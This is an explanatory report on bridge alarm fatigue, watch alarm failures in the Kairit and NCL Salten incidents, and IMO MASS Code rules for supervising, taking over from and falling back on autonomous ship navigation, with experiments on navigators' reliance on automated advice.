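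The researchers chose ships with good safety records, reasoning that any problem there would probably exist elsewhere too. However, the alarm rates may not apply to other ships, because the sample contained no container ships or bulk carriers, and a third of it was cruise ships, which have far more equipment than a small cargo ship.

The interviews also revealed a weakness in the four priorities. According to Schliemann-Haug, none of the officers distinguished between alarms and warnings, even after the interviewers explained the terms. A frequent example was the electronic chart's "crossing area" alert, officially a warning. Asked what value it had, an experienced chief mate answered, "Honestly… it brings none."

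In a letter attached to the survey, the captain of one of the world's ten largest cruise ships reported that the ship's navigation equipment had produced 2,748 audible alerts in 14 days, or 196 a day. The most common alert sounded when the ship was about to leave the corridor around its planned route. During arrivals it sounded every 10 or 15 seconds, on 12 displays that were not synchronized. The alarms reached 85 decibels on a bridge with a background level of 55 to 60, and the helmsman could not always hear the helm orders. The captain wrote that taping over the loudspeakers had, in the past, been about the only way to reduce the noise.

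### Why an accurate system can still be wrong most of the time

Poor settings explain some needless alarms, but a well-designed system also produces many of them when danger is rare. Suppose that a ship meets 10,000 traffic situations and that 1% of them, or 100, need action. The system catches 95% of those and sounds falsely in 5% of the rest:

Real alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alarms = 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

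Share of alarms that are real = 95 / (95 + 495) = 16%

In this hypothetical example, about five out of six alarms are false, even though the system classifies 95% of situations correctly. The next table shows how the share of false alarms changes with each assumption.

| Situations that need action | Share the system catches | False alarms in the rest | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
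| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 95% | 2.5% | 28% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 68% |

Catching every dangerous situation hardly changes how much an officer can trust an alarm, because nearly all the false alarms remain. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% triples the share of alarms that are real. But with stricter alarm limits, the system usually misses more real dangers. If cutting the false alarm rate to 1% also lowered the catch rate to 80%, then 45% of alarms would be real, and the system would miss 20 dangerous situations instead of 5.

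The last row shows why a crew trusts the same software more in a strait where one situation in ten needs action than on an ocean passage where one in a hundred does. A supplier that publishes only a detection rate leaves out most of what an officer needs to know.

Computer security staff face the same problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, cites one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Ships are unlikely to have a ratio this extreme, but an officer has less time to investigate each alert than in the example. Many correct alarms also concern a ship that the officer has already seen and is dealing with, so fewer alarms will seem useful on the bridge than are technically correct.

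An officer who learns that five out of six alarms are false may start to dismiss them all. The officer would be right five times out of six but would also ignore all 95 real alarms.

### Quiet watches and the watch alarm

Long, uneventful watches cause a different problem. Andrew Moll, the UK's chief inspector of marine accidents, wrote in the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) annual report for 2024 that "humans do not make good monitors" and find other things to do when they have too little to occupy them. Riviera reports that he called for a radical rethink of the watchkeeper's role after several collisions, including the Solong's in 2025. Over the past decade, MAIB investigators have repeatedly found watch alarms off or silenced.

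Moll also observed that people can be reluctant to use functions that would alert them to trouble. *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025), published by Nautilus Federation, a group of seafarers' unions, reports that MAIB plans to explore this reluctance in future investigations. Moll's observation is an informed judgement based on accidents, but investigators rarely see the watches on which monitoring worked, so they cannot say how often it fails.

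The bridge navigational watch alarm system does not detect other ships. It checks whether the officer is still active, and calls somebody else if not. Under IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002), it works as follows:

- The system stays silent for a period that the master sets, between 3 and 12 minutes. Pressing a reset button on the bridge starts the period again.
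- If nobody presses the button in time, a light flashes on the bridge.
- After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge.
- After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds where the master or a backup officer is, loud enough to wake them.
- After another 90 seconds, an alarm sounds where other crew members are. The installer can extend this delay to 3 minutes on larger ships, to give the master time to reach the bridge.

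At the longest setting, the master's alarm sounds 12.5 minutes after the officer's last reset. A ship making 16 knots covers 3.3 nautical miles in that time, which is acceptable in the open ocean but may be too far in a fjord. A master who expects narrow waters can choose a shorter period, though the officer then has to press the button more often.

The system has three modes. In automatic mode it runs whenever the autopilot is steering, in "Manual ON" it runs constantly, and in "Manual OFF" it does not run. Only the master should be able to change the mode or the silent period, and the equipment should be tamper-proof. Even so, the system was off on two ships whose officers fell asleep in 2024 and 2025.

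### Kairit and NCL Salten

The Marine Safety Investigation Unit's *MV Kairit Near-grounding in Danish territorial waters* (2025) describes the earlier case. Kairit, a Maltese-registered cargo ship with a crew of eight, left Mukran in Germany at 22:00 on 12 October 2024 with 4,400 tonnes of wheat. The chief officer had probably been awake since about 07:00 that day. He rested for at most two hours after departure, then took over the watch at midnight and was due to keep it until 07:00.

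At 05:05 the ship entered a traffic lane between Sweden and Denmark. At about 05:40 the chief officer sent the lookout to make a safety round and check the bilges, a routine task on loaded voyages. The chief officer sat down and soon fell asleep. The ship should have turned about ten minutes later but held its course.

The Swedish traffic service for the strait noticed the problem and called Kairit, but got no answer. Its staff had already called the ship once that morning about a late turn, and thought the officer sounded tired. At 06:15 they alerted Denmark's maritime assistance service. From 06:18 the Danish staff tried radio calls, digital distress-system alerts and a phone call to the company, which also rang the ship. At about 06:50 the master came up to take over the watch and found the phone ringing, the alarms sounding and the chief officer asleep. Kairit was a mile and a half off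 course and heading for the Danish coast, but the master turned it away in time.

The watch alarm was off. The master could not remember whether he had switched it on after leaving port, and the chief officer could not remember its state when he took over. People ashore noticed the missed turn and called for more than half an hour, but their calls sounded only on the bridge, beside a man in deep sleep. If the watch alarm had been on, it would have sounded in somebody else's cabin and, even at its longest setting, would probably have woken the master soon after 06:00.

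The investigators saw the lookout's absence as a way of coping with too many tasks for too few people, rather than as simple carelessness. The chief officer's recorded hours of rest met the STCW rules, and the crew size met the legal minimum. The ship had only eight cabins, so the company could not have added anyone.

On 22 May 2025 the container ship NCL Salten failed to turn in the Trondheim Fjord and ran ashore at about 16 knots, stopping on the lawn of a house. The second officer was alone on watch. DailyMare's *NCL Salten grounds again in Norway* reports that none of the 16 crew were hurt and no fuel leaked. It was the ship's third grounding in Norwegian waters in three years.

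According to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025), the officer charged with negligent navigation admitted falling asleep but said no alarm had sounded. Inspectors confirmed that the watch alarm had been off before the grounding, which fits his account. They ordered the crew to repair the alarm system before the ship left the dock, so it may also have been faulty. The inspectors found that the company's safety management system fell short of requirements as well.

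A spokesperson for the Norwegian Maritime Authority said that the alarm might have prevented the accident if it had been on. That depends on when the officer fell asleep. If he had last reset it less than about three miles from the shore and the silent period was 12 minutes, the ship would have grounded before the alarm reached the master.

The problem persists. In May 2026 the MAIB published *Is your watch alarm operational?* (2026), a safety flyer for the fishing industry on the dangers of fatigue and of keeping watch alone. It accompanied the MAIB's report on the fishing vessel Crystal Stream, which grounded in a Scottish loch in June 2025 and was lost.

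### Remedies and their costs

Better alarm settings would reduce the number of alarms. On one of the two sister ships, the captain had ordered more relaxed chart and radar settings than company policy prescribed, and the observers counted less than a third as many alarms as on the other ship. The first ship also visited more open ports and met slightly lighter traffic, so the settings explain only part of the difference. The cruise ship captain who wrote the letter had already cut the alarms as far as seemed safe, and warned that cutting them further might compromise the electronic chart.

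Sometimes the crew can remove the cause instead. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues describe a week-long campaign on one cruise ship against the ten most frequent engine-room alarms. The causes included a tank that needed topping up and two incorrectly mounted valves. The crew dealt with six of the ten alarms that week, and the owner dealt with the rest later. Together the ten had accounted for nearly half of the ship's alarms over the previous six months. That figure is an estimate of the benefit based on past data, not a before-and-after measurement. The researchers advise crews to repair faults before changing alarm limits, because a changed limit can hide a fault. Bridge teams could also start with their most frequent alarms, but many of their nuisance alarms come from traffic and narrow channels, which they cannot remove.

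The evidence from seafarers is strongly against collision and chart alarms that the crew cannot silence. Engineers in the survey described two people having to stop all other work to acknowledge alarms and end the noise so that they could think. If the crew cannot silence equipment through its controls, they may find another way, as the captain's tape suggests. Riviera reports that some crews physically bypass alarm circuits.

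The case for removing the "Manual OFF" mode is stronger for the watch alarm, because an alert officer can keep it quiet with one button. Makers can also connect the alarm to other bridge equipment, so that ordinary use of the radar resets it. In automatic mode it stops when the autopilot is off, so the crew do not need "Manual OFF" to keep it quiet in port. Removing "Manual OFF" would prevent a master from forgetting to switch the system back on, as may have happened on Kairit. The crew would still need some way to isolate a faulty unit, and using it should leave a visible trace.

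A signal ashore could tell the company that a ship's watch alarm is off. The 2002 standard includes alarms elsewhere on the ship but no message to the company. If Kairit had sent one when it left port with the watch alarm off, somebody could have phoned the master while he was still on the bridge, almost eight hours before the officer fell asleep. The signal would need a reliable link and a person to answer it at night. It should also be limited to ships under way on autopilot, or routine stops in port would cause too many false alarms. Kairit's company chose a simpler measure and now checks the use of watch alarms during internal audits and inspections. These checks may improve habits, but they cannot alert the company when an alarm is off between checks.

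A second person on the bridge can notice a sleeping officer without any equipment. Kairit had a lookout on duty, but he was elsewhere in the ship when he was needed. A lookout can therefore help only if someone else does the safety rounds, and on a ship with eight cabins that means assigning another crew member or leaving some work undone. A lookout can also be tired, although two people are less likely to fall asleep at the same time.

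The company has since changed Kairit's crew to include a third watchkeeper. If the master and both officers share the watch equally, each stands eight hours a day instead of twelve. The shorter hours should make the officer on watch less likely to fall asleep, which an alarm cannot do. The investigators also recommended that Malta reconsider its minimum crew rules for ships with little accommodation and frequent port calls.

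## How a person supervises, takes over and overrides

With an advisory system, an officer overrides a recommendation by not following it, because the officer already has the helm. If software is steering, a person has to take control back first, and the ships keep getting closer to each other while that happens. The MASS Code sets out how the takeover should work but doesn't specify a time for it in minutes or seconds.

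### What the Code requires of oversight

IMO says that the crew and remote operators of a MASS should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it and check its decisions where appropriate, and intervene or override it. The Code's chapter on software turns these abilities into design requirements. Operators should receive accurate and timely information, be able to check at any moment how well the software performs a task, and be able to take over fast enough to keep the risk low.

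In an encounter with another ship, an operator therefore needs to see which vessels the software has detected, what it is about to do, and the radar and camera pictures that decision is based on. An operator who sees only the planned turn can still override it but cannot check it. The words "as appropriate" also allow software to turn the ship without a person approving each manoeuvre in advance.

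Under the stricter rule for voyage plans, the navigation system should be unable to use a plan, or any change to one, until the master has checked and approved it. The system then follows the route within preset limits and alerts the master if conditions call for leaving the plan. A small turn to avoid another ship stays within those limits. It is less clear whether the system may turn a mile off the route without new approval, because IMO wants both timely avoiding action and the master's approval of changes. A company can largely avoid the conflict by having the master approve a wide corridor in deep water and a narrow one near shoals.

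The override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and immediate. A switch that cuts out the navigation computer and connects a joystick directly to the steering gear would still work if the navigation program froze, but a stop button on the program's own screen might freeze with it. The override should also be available wherever someone can control navigation, which may mean both the bridge and a centre ashore.

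The delay on the link is short compared with the time an operator needs to understand the traffic. A signal takes about half a second to go from shore to ship and back through a high-orbit satellite, and a ship at 15 knots moves four metres in that time. IMO therefore wants operators to have "ample time and sufficient information" before they assume responsibility. A system can offer both ample time and an immediate override only if it alerts the operator early.

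### One master at a time

Every maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) should have a human master, whatever the software is doing. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. More than one master can serve during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at any time. Before taking command at a centre, a new master needs enough time to learn the situation and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre.

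Command is separate from control. An operator can steer while the master holds command, just as an officer of the watch does on an ordinary ship. Control may change hands many times in a voyage, whereas a transfer of command is closer to a change of captain in port. Companies would do well to transfer command in quiet water, because a transfer during an encounter could leave people unsure who has the final say and, later, who was liable.

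CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports, explains in *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number* that a remote operator can control only one vessel at a time, but a master ashore may command several. The MASS Code sets no maximum for either role, but it provides that when an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over. A master with emergencies on two ships at once cannot do that for both, so the centre needs a second qualified master ready to take one of them.

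### A handover, step by step

In the earlier crossing example, own ship heads north at 15 knots, the other ship heads west at 10, and they will pass 0.28 miles apart. Suppose now that own ship has nobody on board and its software cannot tell what kind of vessel is approaching. Twelve minutes before the closest approach, it calls for an operator. The handover has five steps:

1. **Alert.** The workstation shows which ship needs help and why.
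2. **Picture.** The operator checks the radar, chart and cameras, and finds out what the software is doing.
3. **Acceptance.** The operator deliberately accepts control. The software steers until then, because a transfer should never leave the ship without control.
4. **Confirmation.** The displays ashore and on board both show that the centre now has control. The system should make it impossible for two places to exercise control at once.
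5. **Action.** The operator orders a turn and checks that the ship responds.

An operator who doesn't confirm that control has transferred may order a turn while the software still has control. The ship then does not respond, and the operator loses time working out why.

The times in the next table are assumptions, in minutes and seconds, chosen to show how quickly the steps add up.

| Step | Operator watching only this ship | Operator busy with another ship |
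|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 0:15 | 1:00 |
| Understand the situation | 1:30 | 3:00 |
| Accept control | 0:15 | 0:15 |
| Confirm who has control | 0:15 | 0:15 |
| Decide and order a turn | 0:45 | 1:00 |
| Ship settles on its new course | 1:00 | 1:00 |
| **Total** | **4:00** | **6:30** |
| Time left before closest approach | 8:00 | 5:30 |
| CPA after a 30-degree turn to starboard | 0.55 miles | 0.30 miles |

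The busy operator completes every step correctly and gains almost nothing, since the ships would have passed 0.28 miles apart anyway. For this encounter and this turn, the result depends on the minutes left when the turn takes effect:

CPA in miles = 0.1014 × minutes left − 0.261

Each minute of delay costs a tenth of a mile. If the turn takes effect less than 5.3 minutes before the closest approach, it brings the ships closer together than doing nothing. To pass at half a mile, the turn has to take effect 7.5 minutes before, and the time available for the handover follows by subtraction:

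Time available = 12 − 7.5 = 4.5 minutes

A larger turn can take effect later. A 60-degree turn still gives half a mile of clearance if it takes effect 3.9 minutes before the closest approach, but the ship needs longer to turn that far and must have deep, empty water to starboard.

If the alert comes only 6 minutes before the closest approach, the subtraction gives a negative number. Even the operator with one ship to watch would then complete the 30-degree turn with only two minutes left and cut the passing distance to 0.06 miles. The busy operator would finish half a minute after the closest approach. Software that cannot alert the operator early enough has to make an avoiding manoeuvre itself or enter a fallback state, without waiting for a response.

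### Fallback states, and why stopping is not always safe

Under the Code, a ship is in a degraded state when one system is outside its design limits but the ship is still within its operational envelope, for example after one of two radars fails. If the second radar fails in fog, the ship may have to leave its envelope and enter a fallback state. If the ship cannot maintain that state, the company activates a contingency plan. A ship that is outside its envelope but has not reached a fallback state may be in an unsafe state.

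Designers should define each fallback state in advance, assess its risks and make it testable. No single fallback state suits all waters, and IMO wants a ship to have at least two independent ones ready throughout normal operation if its risk assessment shows they are needed.

| Possible fallback | Where it can work | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the route at lower speed | Open water, with sensors working | Traffic or shoals that call for a decision |
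| Stop and hold position | Plenty of room and little wind or current | Other vessels that do not notice the ship |
| Anchor | Shallow water, clear of cables and traffic lanes | Deep water, or too much speed |
| Go to an agreed waiting area | Coastal routes with such areas nearby | A fault in the engine, steering or positioning |

Talbot, writing for IMarEST, says the fallback provisions may be the most complex part of the Code. A ship also has to detect when it is approaching its limits. Wind speed is easy to measure, but a camera partly blinded by glare may keep showing an empty sea. Talbot expects these problems to be considerably harder for a harbour tug working among crewed vessels than for a coastal survey craft.

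Stopping can be riskier for a large ship than for a car or a factory robot, which is usually safest at rest. A large ship can need more than a mile to stop, and its rudder loses much of its effect as it slows. Once stopped, it drifts with wind and current and may block a channel. Under COLREG, a ship that has stopped without anchoring is still under way and has to keep clear of others as before, unless it is truly unable to manoeuvre and shows the signals for that. IMO states explicitly that a MASS has no privilege over conventional ships.

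In the crossing example, stopping late is more dangerous than carrying on. If own ship starts to stop six minutes before the closest approach and slows steadily over 1.5 miles, it loses the lead that would have carried it across the other ship's bow, and the two pass about 0.06 miles (110 metres) apart. Carrying on would have left 0.28 miles between them. If own ship starts to stop at the 12-minute alert instead, it comes to rest more than a mile short of the other ship's track. The safety of this fallback therefore depends on when it starts, so the software has to calculate its effect on nearby traffic before choosing it.

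CHIRP describes a near miss in which an uncrewed vessel and its support boat left a fuelling jetty and met many yachts entering the harbour. Neither could manoeuvre safely among them. CHIRP advises crews not to move if the picture is unclear. A vessel still alongside the jetty can safely follow that advice, but it is of little use to one already surrounded by other boats.

### Staffing a remote operations centre

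Remote operators should hold at least the qualifications that STCW requires for the same work at sea, plus training in remote operations and in the particular ship. They should also take part in testing the system before it is certified. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency that derived the necessary skills from a small container ship, a passenger and vehicle ferry, and a bulk carrier. DNV has published its own competence standard for these operators.

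Qualifications earned at sea do not cover everything a remote operator needs. In a report on a capsized survey craft, CHIRP notes that remote teams often include highly experienced, well-qualified officers, but that it is difficult to keep training and certification standards up to date with the technology. An operator ashore has to get from a screen the information that an officer on the bridge gets by feeling the ship heel in a turn and hearing the engine change.

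Two organisations can share an uncrewed vessel if each controls a different function. MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* (2026) reports that the uncrewed vessel Pioneer left Plymouth's Turnchapel Wharf on 22 June 2026, worked 16 to 20 nautical miles offshore until 26 June, and spent more than 100 hours at sea without anyone touching it. The builder, ACUA Ocean, monitored and controlled the vessel from its Plymouth centre, while another company operated an onboard radio direction-finder from a centre near Cheltenham. Under the MASS Code, remote work on other equipment should not endanger the navigation system.

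A hundred-hour voyage has 25 four-hour watches, and three operators each working eight hours a day could cover them at one desk. Staffing a desk permanently takes 168 hours of work a week, more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and sickness. A company that replaces a small crew with one desk per ship may therefore save little, so it has a strong reason to give each operator several ships.

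MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) gives the minimum safe manning on board X18, a 4.58-metre British survey craft, as zero. That figure does not settle how many people must watch from ashore, which the MASS Code addresses by having the flag State also set minimum staffing for the centre, ship by ship. A centre that operates several ships should also have one overall plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, approved by each flag State involved. If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the flag State may have to review the assumptions behind the approval.

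An example shows why such a review is needed. Suppose each ship needs ten minutes of an operator's full attention twice in an eight-hour watch, at random times. Each ship occupies the operator for about 4% of the watch. With three ships, a new call has an 8% chance of arriving while the operator is dealing with another, so calls overlap about once every two watches. With ten ships, the chance is 32% and calls overlap about six times per watch, some thirteen times as often as with three ships.

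Real calls are not independent, because fog, a satellite failure or a software fault can make every ship call at once. A centre that copes on an average day may then fail completely. The Code addresses this by giving alarm priority to abnormal situations that affect more than one ship. An alarm alerts the operator but doesn't provide extra staff, so the watchkeeping plan has to specify who comes to help and how fast.

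### When the connection fails

A link between ship and centre should keep its full capacity after any single failure. In practice this requires at least two independent routes, such as satellite and mobile phone networks. If capacity falls, the system should send the most important data first. Alarms and helm orders would normally go ahead of video, so the operator may lose the camera picture when it would help most, which would make the second step of the handover take longer.

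If the link fails completely, the operator can no longer override anything. The ship has to detect the loss and start a fallback on its own, after a wait set by the designer. A long wait leaves the ship unsupervised while it covers, at 15 knots, a quarter of a nautical mile every minute. Shortening the wait causes more needless fallbacks, some of them in traffic. The right wait depends on the voyage, and the IMO expects connection requirements to differ between open sea and port.

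A break in the link in the middle of a handover is worse, because the ship and the centre may each treat the other as in control. One solution is to let the centre's control expire unless the ship receives a renewal every few seconds. Both sides then know that control has returned to the ship after a break. Once the link is back, the operator should restart the handover from the beginning, since the traffic has moved.

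If an attacker gets into the centre, the link still works and the orders look genuine. The Code therefore calls for a separate way to isolate a compromised centre. The ship should then enter a fallback state or accept control from somewhere else, and the centre should not reconnect until somebody has verified that it is secure.

### Accidents with uncrewed craft

The fullest official investigation so far concerns a collision on Lake Erie on 10 August 2024. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the findings that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released on 27 October 2026. NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, was operating an uncrewed research craft less than five metres long. The craft was in a hold mode that returned it to set points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. A 45-foot pleasure boat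 ran into the craft, which jammed in one of the boat's propeller units. One person had a minor injury.

The remote pilot on duty was working from home and the craft's navigation cameras were off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026). The boat approached at about 20 knots. Only a foot of the craft's hull stood above the water, in three-foot waves, so the boat's driver had little chance of seeing it. The boat's radar and AIS were also off, which is legal for a vessel of that size. The Maritime Executive reports that AIS would have shown the craft's position, but Schuler reports that the AIS sets usually found on local pleasure boats were unlikely to detect it.

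The NTSB found that the monitoring was passive and insufficient for the conditions. The craft could not assess or avoid traffic by itself, and its pilot was not watching the water, so it effectively had no lookout. Working cameras would have helped only if the pilot had reacted quickly. A boat at 20 knots covers a nautical mile in three minutes, so the four-minute handover in the table would have come too late. But a pilot already in control could have moved the craft about 280 metres in those three minutes, even at 3 knots.

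This accident also shows that staying in one place does not protect a craft in a busy area. The NTSB recommended that NOAA match its remote monitoring to each vessel's actual level of autonomy, surroundings and mode of operation. It also wants NOAA to test whether the kinds of vessel its craft are likely to meet can detect them. Two days after the accident, the Coast Guard was requesting details of the craft's lighting and collision-avoidance system (NOAA, 2024).

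On 19 September 2025, the British survey craft X18 sank after colliding with Iceni Legend, a 22.4-metre vessel taking technicians to a turbine. X18 was carrying out an underwater survey in a wind farm 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe. Iceni Legend took in water through its bow but reached port unaided. MAIB has completed its investigation, which examined how well the two vessels could see and communicate with each other. In September 2026 it was still drafting the full report and had published no conclusions on the cause.

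CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* may describe the same accident, but it does not name the vessels. The crew transfer vessel was reportedly heading into the sun's reflection, and its crew did not see the low-lying USV, which sank immediately after the collision. CHIRP works from confidential reports, so its account is weaker evidence than an official finding.

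These craft were all far smaller than the ships covered by the MASS Code. The findings about low hulls do not apply to container ships, which are easy to see. The Lake Erie finding about monitoring still applies, because a remote pilot can neglect a large ship's cameras just as easily, and the consequences would be much worse.

### Can an operator always be ready?

Under the Code, crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions, without risk to the outcome of the task. An inspector can check whether they have the equipment and skill to take over, but being prepared depends on their attention at a particular moment, which may be six hours into a quiet night.

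Requiring companies to keep an operator ready makes sense because designers cannot foresee every situation, and COLREG leaves many decisions to seamanship, which software reproduces poorly. Another benefit is that companies must provide working displays, early alerts and enough staff, and cannot appoint a remote pilot in name only.

The objection is that long passive monitoring makes operators less ready to take over. The better the software works, the less they have to do and the less they know about the traffic when a call comes. The UK's chief accident investigator made the same point about ordinary ships' bridges when he wrote that people are poor monitors. An officer on board at least has the view from the windows and something at stake. Experiments have measured how people perform after relying on automation, but an owner can see without an exact figure that nobody can stay fully alert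 for a whole watch.

So no centre can meet the requirement if it is read literally. The rest of the Code seems to allow for this, because fallback states would hardly be necessary if a prepared person could always take over. A more workable reading applies readiness to the operator and the system together. The system should alert the operator early enough for a tired person to respond, and protect the ship if nobody does.

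IMO wants watch duties to keep operators attentive. A centre could do this by having operators plot traffic, make the radio calls and approve route changes instead of only watching a screen. Shorter watches would also help, and the centre could install its own version of the watch alarm to call a colleague if an operator stops responding. All these measures have drawbacks. For example, real tasks take up time that the company had hoped operators would spend on other ships, while tasks invented to keep them alert soon become routine button-pressing.

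Risk analysts have begun to account for the operator. Neurohr and colleagues describe a method from the European Maritime Safety Agency for identifying when a remote centre must intervene, what information it needs, and whether its operators are monitoring actively or passively. Analysts then assess the centre as a safeguard, partly by its response time and workload. Such work is still rare, and one review they cite found only two risk studies of automated ships that explicitly dealt with communication with a remote centre.

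Companies could also measure readiness directly, with unannounced handovers in clear water or against simulated traffic. If operators complete 59 drills in a row within the time limit, and the drills are typical of real calls, the company can be 95% confident that operators would exceed the limit in less than 5% of real calls. The drills should include the end of night watches and moments when the operator is busy with another ship. Frequent drills will also make operators more alert, so a company that stops them after approval can no longer rely on the result.

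## What experiments show about navigators and machine advice

A person who supervises collision-avoidance software can err by accepting wrong advice (automation bias) or by rejecting correct advice (undue rejection). A new display or training course may reduce one error and increase the other, so a good experiment measures both. Most maritime studies so far measure something easier, such as what navigators think of a system or how well they understand its plans.

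### Explaining a recommended manoeuvre

A contrastive explanation shows the supervisor why the software chose one manoeuvre over another. Jose and colleagues generated such explanations from the seven-cost planner described earlier. Their program compares the proposed manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn to port. For each comparison, it finds the cost on which the proposal has the biggest advantage and expresses it in terms a navigator can use, such as a passing distance or a COLREG rule number.

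Four mariners who held or had held senior deck officer certificates watched videos of four simulated encounters and decided whether to accept the manoeuvre the software proposed. All four accepted it in the two encounters with a single ship. When own ship met two ships head-on, three of the four declined because they wanted to talk to the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that broke a COLREG rule. One declined in the last encounter, where own ship had to give way to one crossing vessel and hold its course for another.

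The mariners rated the explanations as useful for understanding the software but were unsure whether they had enough information to decide. The explanations also gave them more to process. One mariner largely ignored the explanations in the simplest encounter because the plotted track was clear enough, while another expected them to speed up reactions in encounters with several ships. The researchers therefore suggest showing explanations on request.

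The study can't show whether explanations lead to better decisions, because the mariners had explanations in every encounter. They could also pause and rewind the video, and the software used the other ships' exact positions. Jose and colleagues add that some of the enthusiasm may have been due to novelty.

The method also has a built-in bias. It selects only from the costs on which the proposal beats the alternative, so the navigator never learns where the alternative is better. If the software has plotted another ship in the wrong place, the explanation will use the same wrong position. Such explanations could therefore make wrong advice more convincing, and ruling that out would require testing them on wrong advice.

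Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, reached more people with an online survey, recruiting through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. Between December 2025 and April 2026, 166 people opened the survey and 66 completed it, about half of them captains or officers of the watch.

Respondents imagined they were the master and the officer had called them to the bridge late. They looked at still images of the traffic and wrote down what they would do. They then saw the same images with a recommendation from a "maritime assistant" and scores showing how much speed and rudder had influenced the recommendation. The first scenario was a simple encounter. The second was ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by.

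Trust in the assistant was nearly the same after both scenarios (p = 0.936, so chance could easily account for the small difference). Respondents tended to disagree that the assistant was unreliable or deceptive, but were neutral about positive statements, such as that they could trust it. They also tended to disagree that they had changed their plans after seeing its advice.

Few respondents had a reason to change their minds, because the advice was always correct and their own answers mostly matched what the researchers expected. The result is therefore weak evidence of healthy independence. The researchers had prepared the advice by hand to simulate a working system, and the assistant made no mistake between the two scenarios that might have lowered the respondents' trust. The survey measures attitudes and gives little evidence of how the same people would act on watch.

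In written comments, several respondents worried about faulty sensors, GPS spoofing and officers who stop thinking for themselves. One wrote, "Junior officers no longer learn to judge traffic situations by their own". The survey found no clear link between trust and age or sea experience, which counts against the common assumption that older officers are more sceptical. However, each age group had only 10 to 19 people, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

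### How much of its reasoning a system should display

Researchers often judge a display by the situation awareness it produces. The three levels of situation awareness are noticing what is around the ship, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next.

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024) reports the main experiment on this question. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system. The experiment used 16 simple and complex traffic situations and four displays that showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes the groundwork, which included observing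 and interviewing 11 navigators and designing the displays in workshops with five.

Navigators who saw more of the system's workings had better situation awareness and no higher mental workload. Complex traffic normally made the situation harder to understand, but the more transparent displays cancelled out that effect. But navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning.

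Whether the delay matters depends on when the advice arrives. In the earlier crossing example, each minute of delay reduced the passing distance by a tenth of a mile, so ten extra seconds of reading would reduce it by less than 0.02 miles. That is harmless with 12 minutes to go, but it could matter in a handover that already leaves too little time. Van de Merwe and colleagues also advise caution in time-critical uses. Their experiment tested how well navigators understood the system. Navigators need that understanding to catch the system's mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that they will intervene.

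A follow-up by Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, had less encouraging results. It tested labels, diagrams and simulations with nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. The participants preferred the displays that helped them predict what would happen next, but the additions did not improve every level of awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency toward passive decision-making. Madsen's 2024 slides, *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, also report that navigators refrained from intervening when it was necessary, although they performed better with the added displays. Seeing the software's plan clearly may lead navigators to watch it unfold instead of asking whether it is a good one.

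An experiment outside shipping, *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, measured the use of advice more directly. Participants managed uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated recommendations. With a more transparent display, they were better at telling when to use the advice and decided faster. The experiment also tested a warning message. When participants trusted the advice too much or too little, the message told them to take their time and check the display carefully, but it did not make them more accurate.

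The two experiments had conflicting results on speed, perhaps because participants in one gave a yes-or-no answer, while those in the other had to understand the whole traffic situation. In both, people benefited from seeing more of how the system works. Zhang and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies and found that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust. The less consistent effect on trust is not a serious drawback, because more trust is desirable only if the system deserves it.

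### Advice that is sometimes wrong

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, came closer to measuring both kinds of error, because they made their software give wrong advice on purpose. In their first experiment, 72 psychology students played a simplified collision-avoidance game on their own computers. In 32 of the 40 encounters they had to turn their ship, and a decision aid called Caskade recommended a direction, which was wrong four times. The students knew that Caskade could err, but not how often, and had eight seconds to choose a turn.

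In an earlier study with a similar aid, students followed its advice 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. If both figures cover the same encounters, they set a minimum for undue rejection:

Right advice refused ≥ 87 − 71 = 16 in every 100 recommendations

That minimum applies only if the students caught every mistake the aid made. If they accepted any wrong advice, they must have refused more of the right advice. Refusing it left less room between the ships, because the students passed the other ship at more than twice the distance when they followed the aid.

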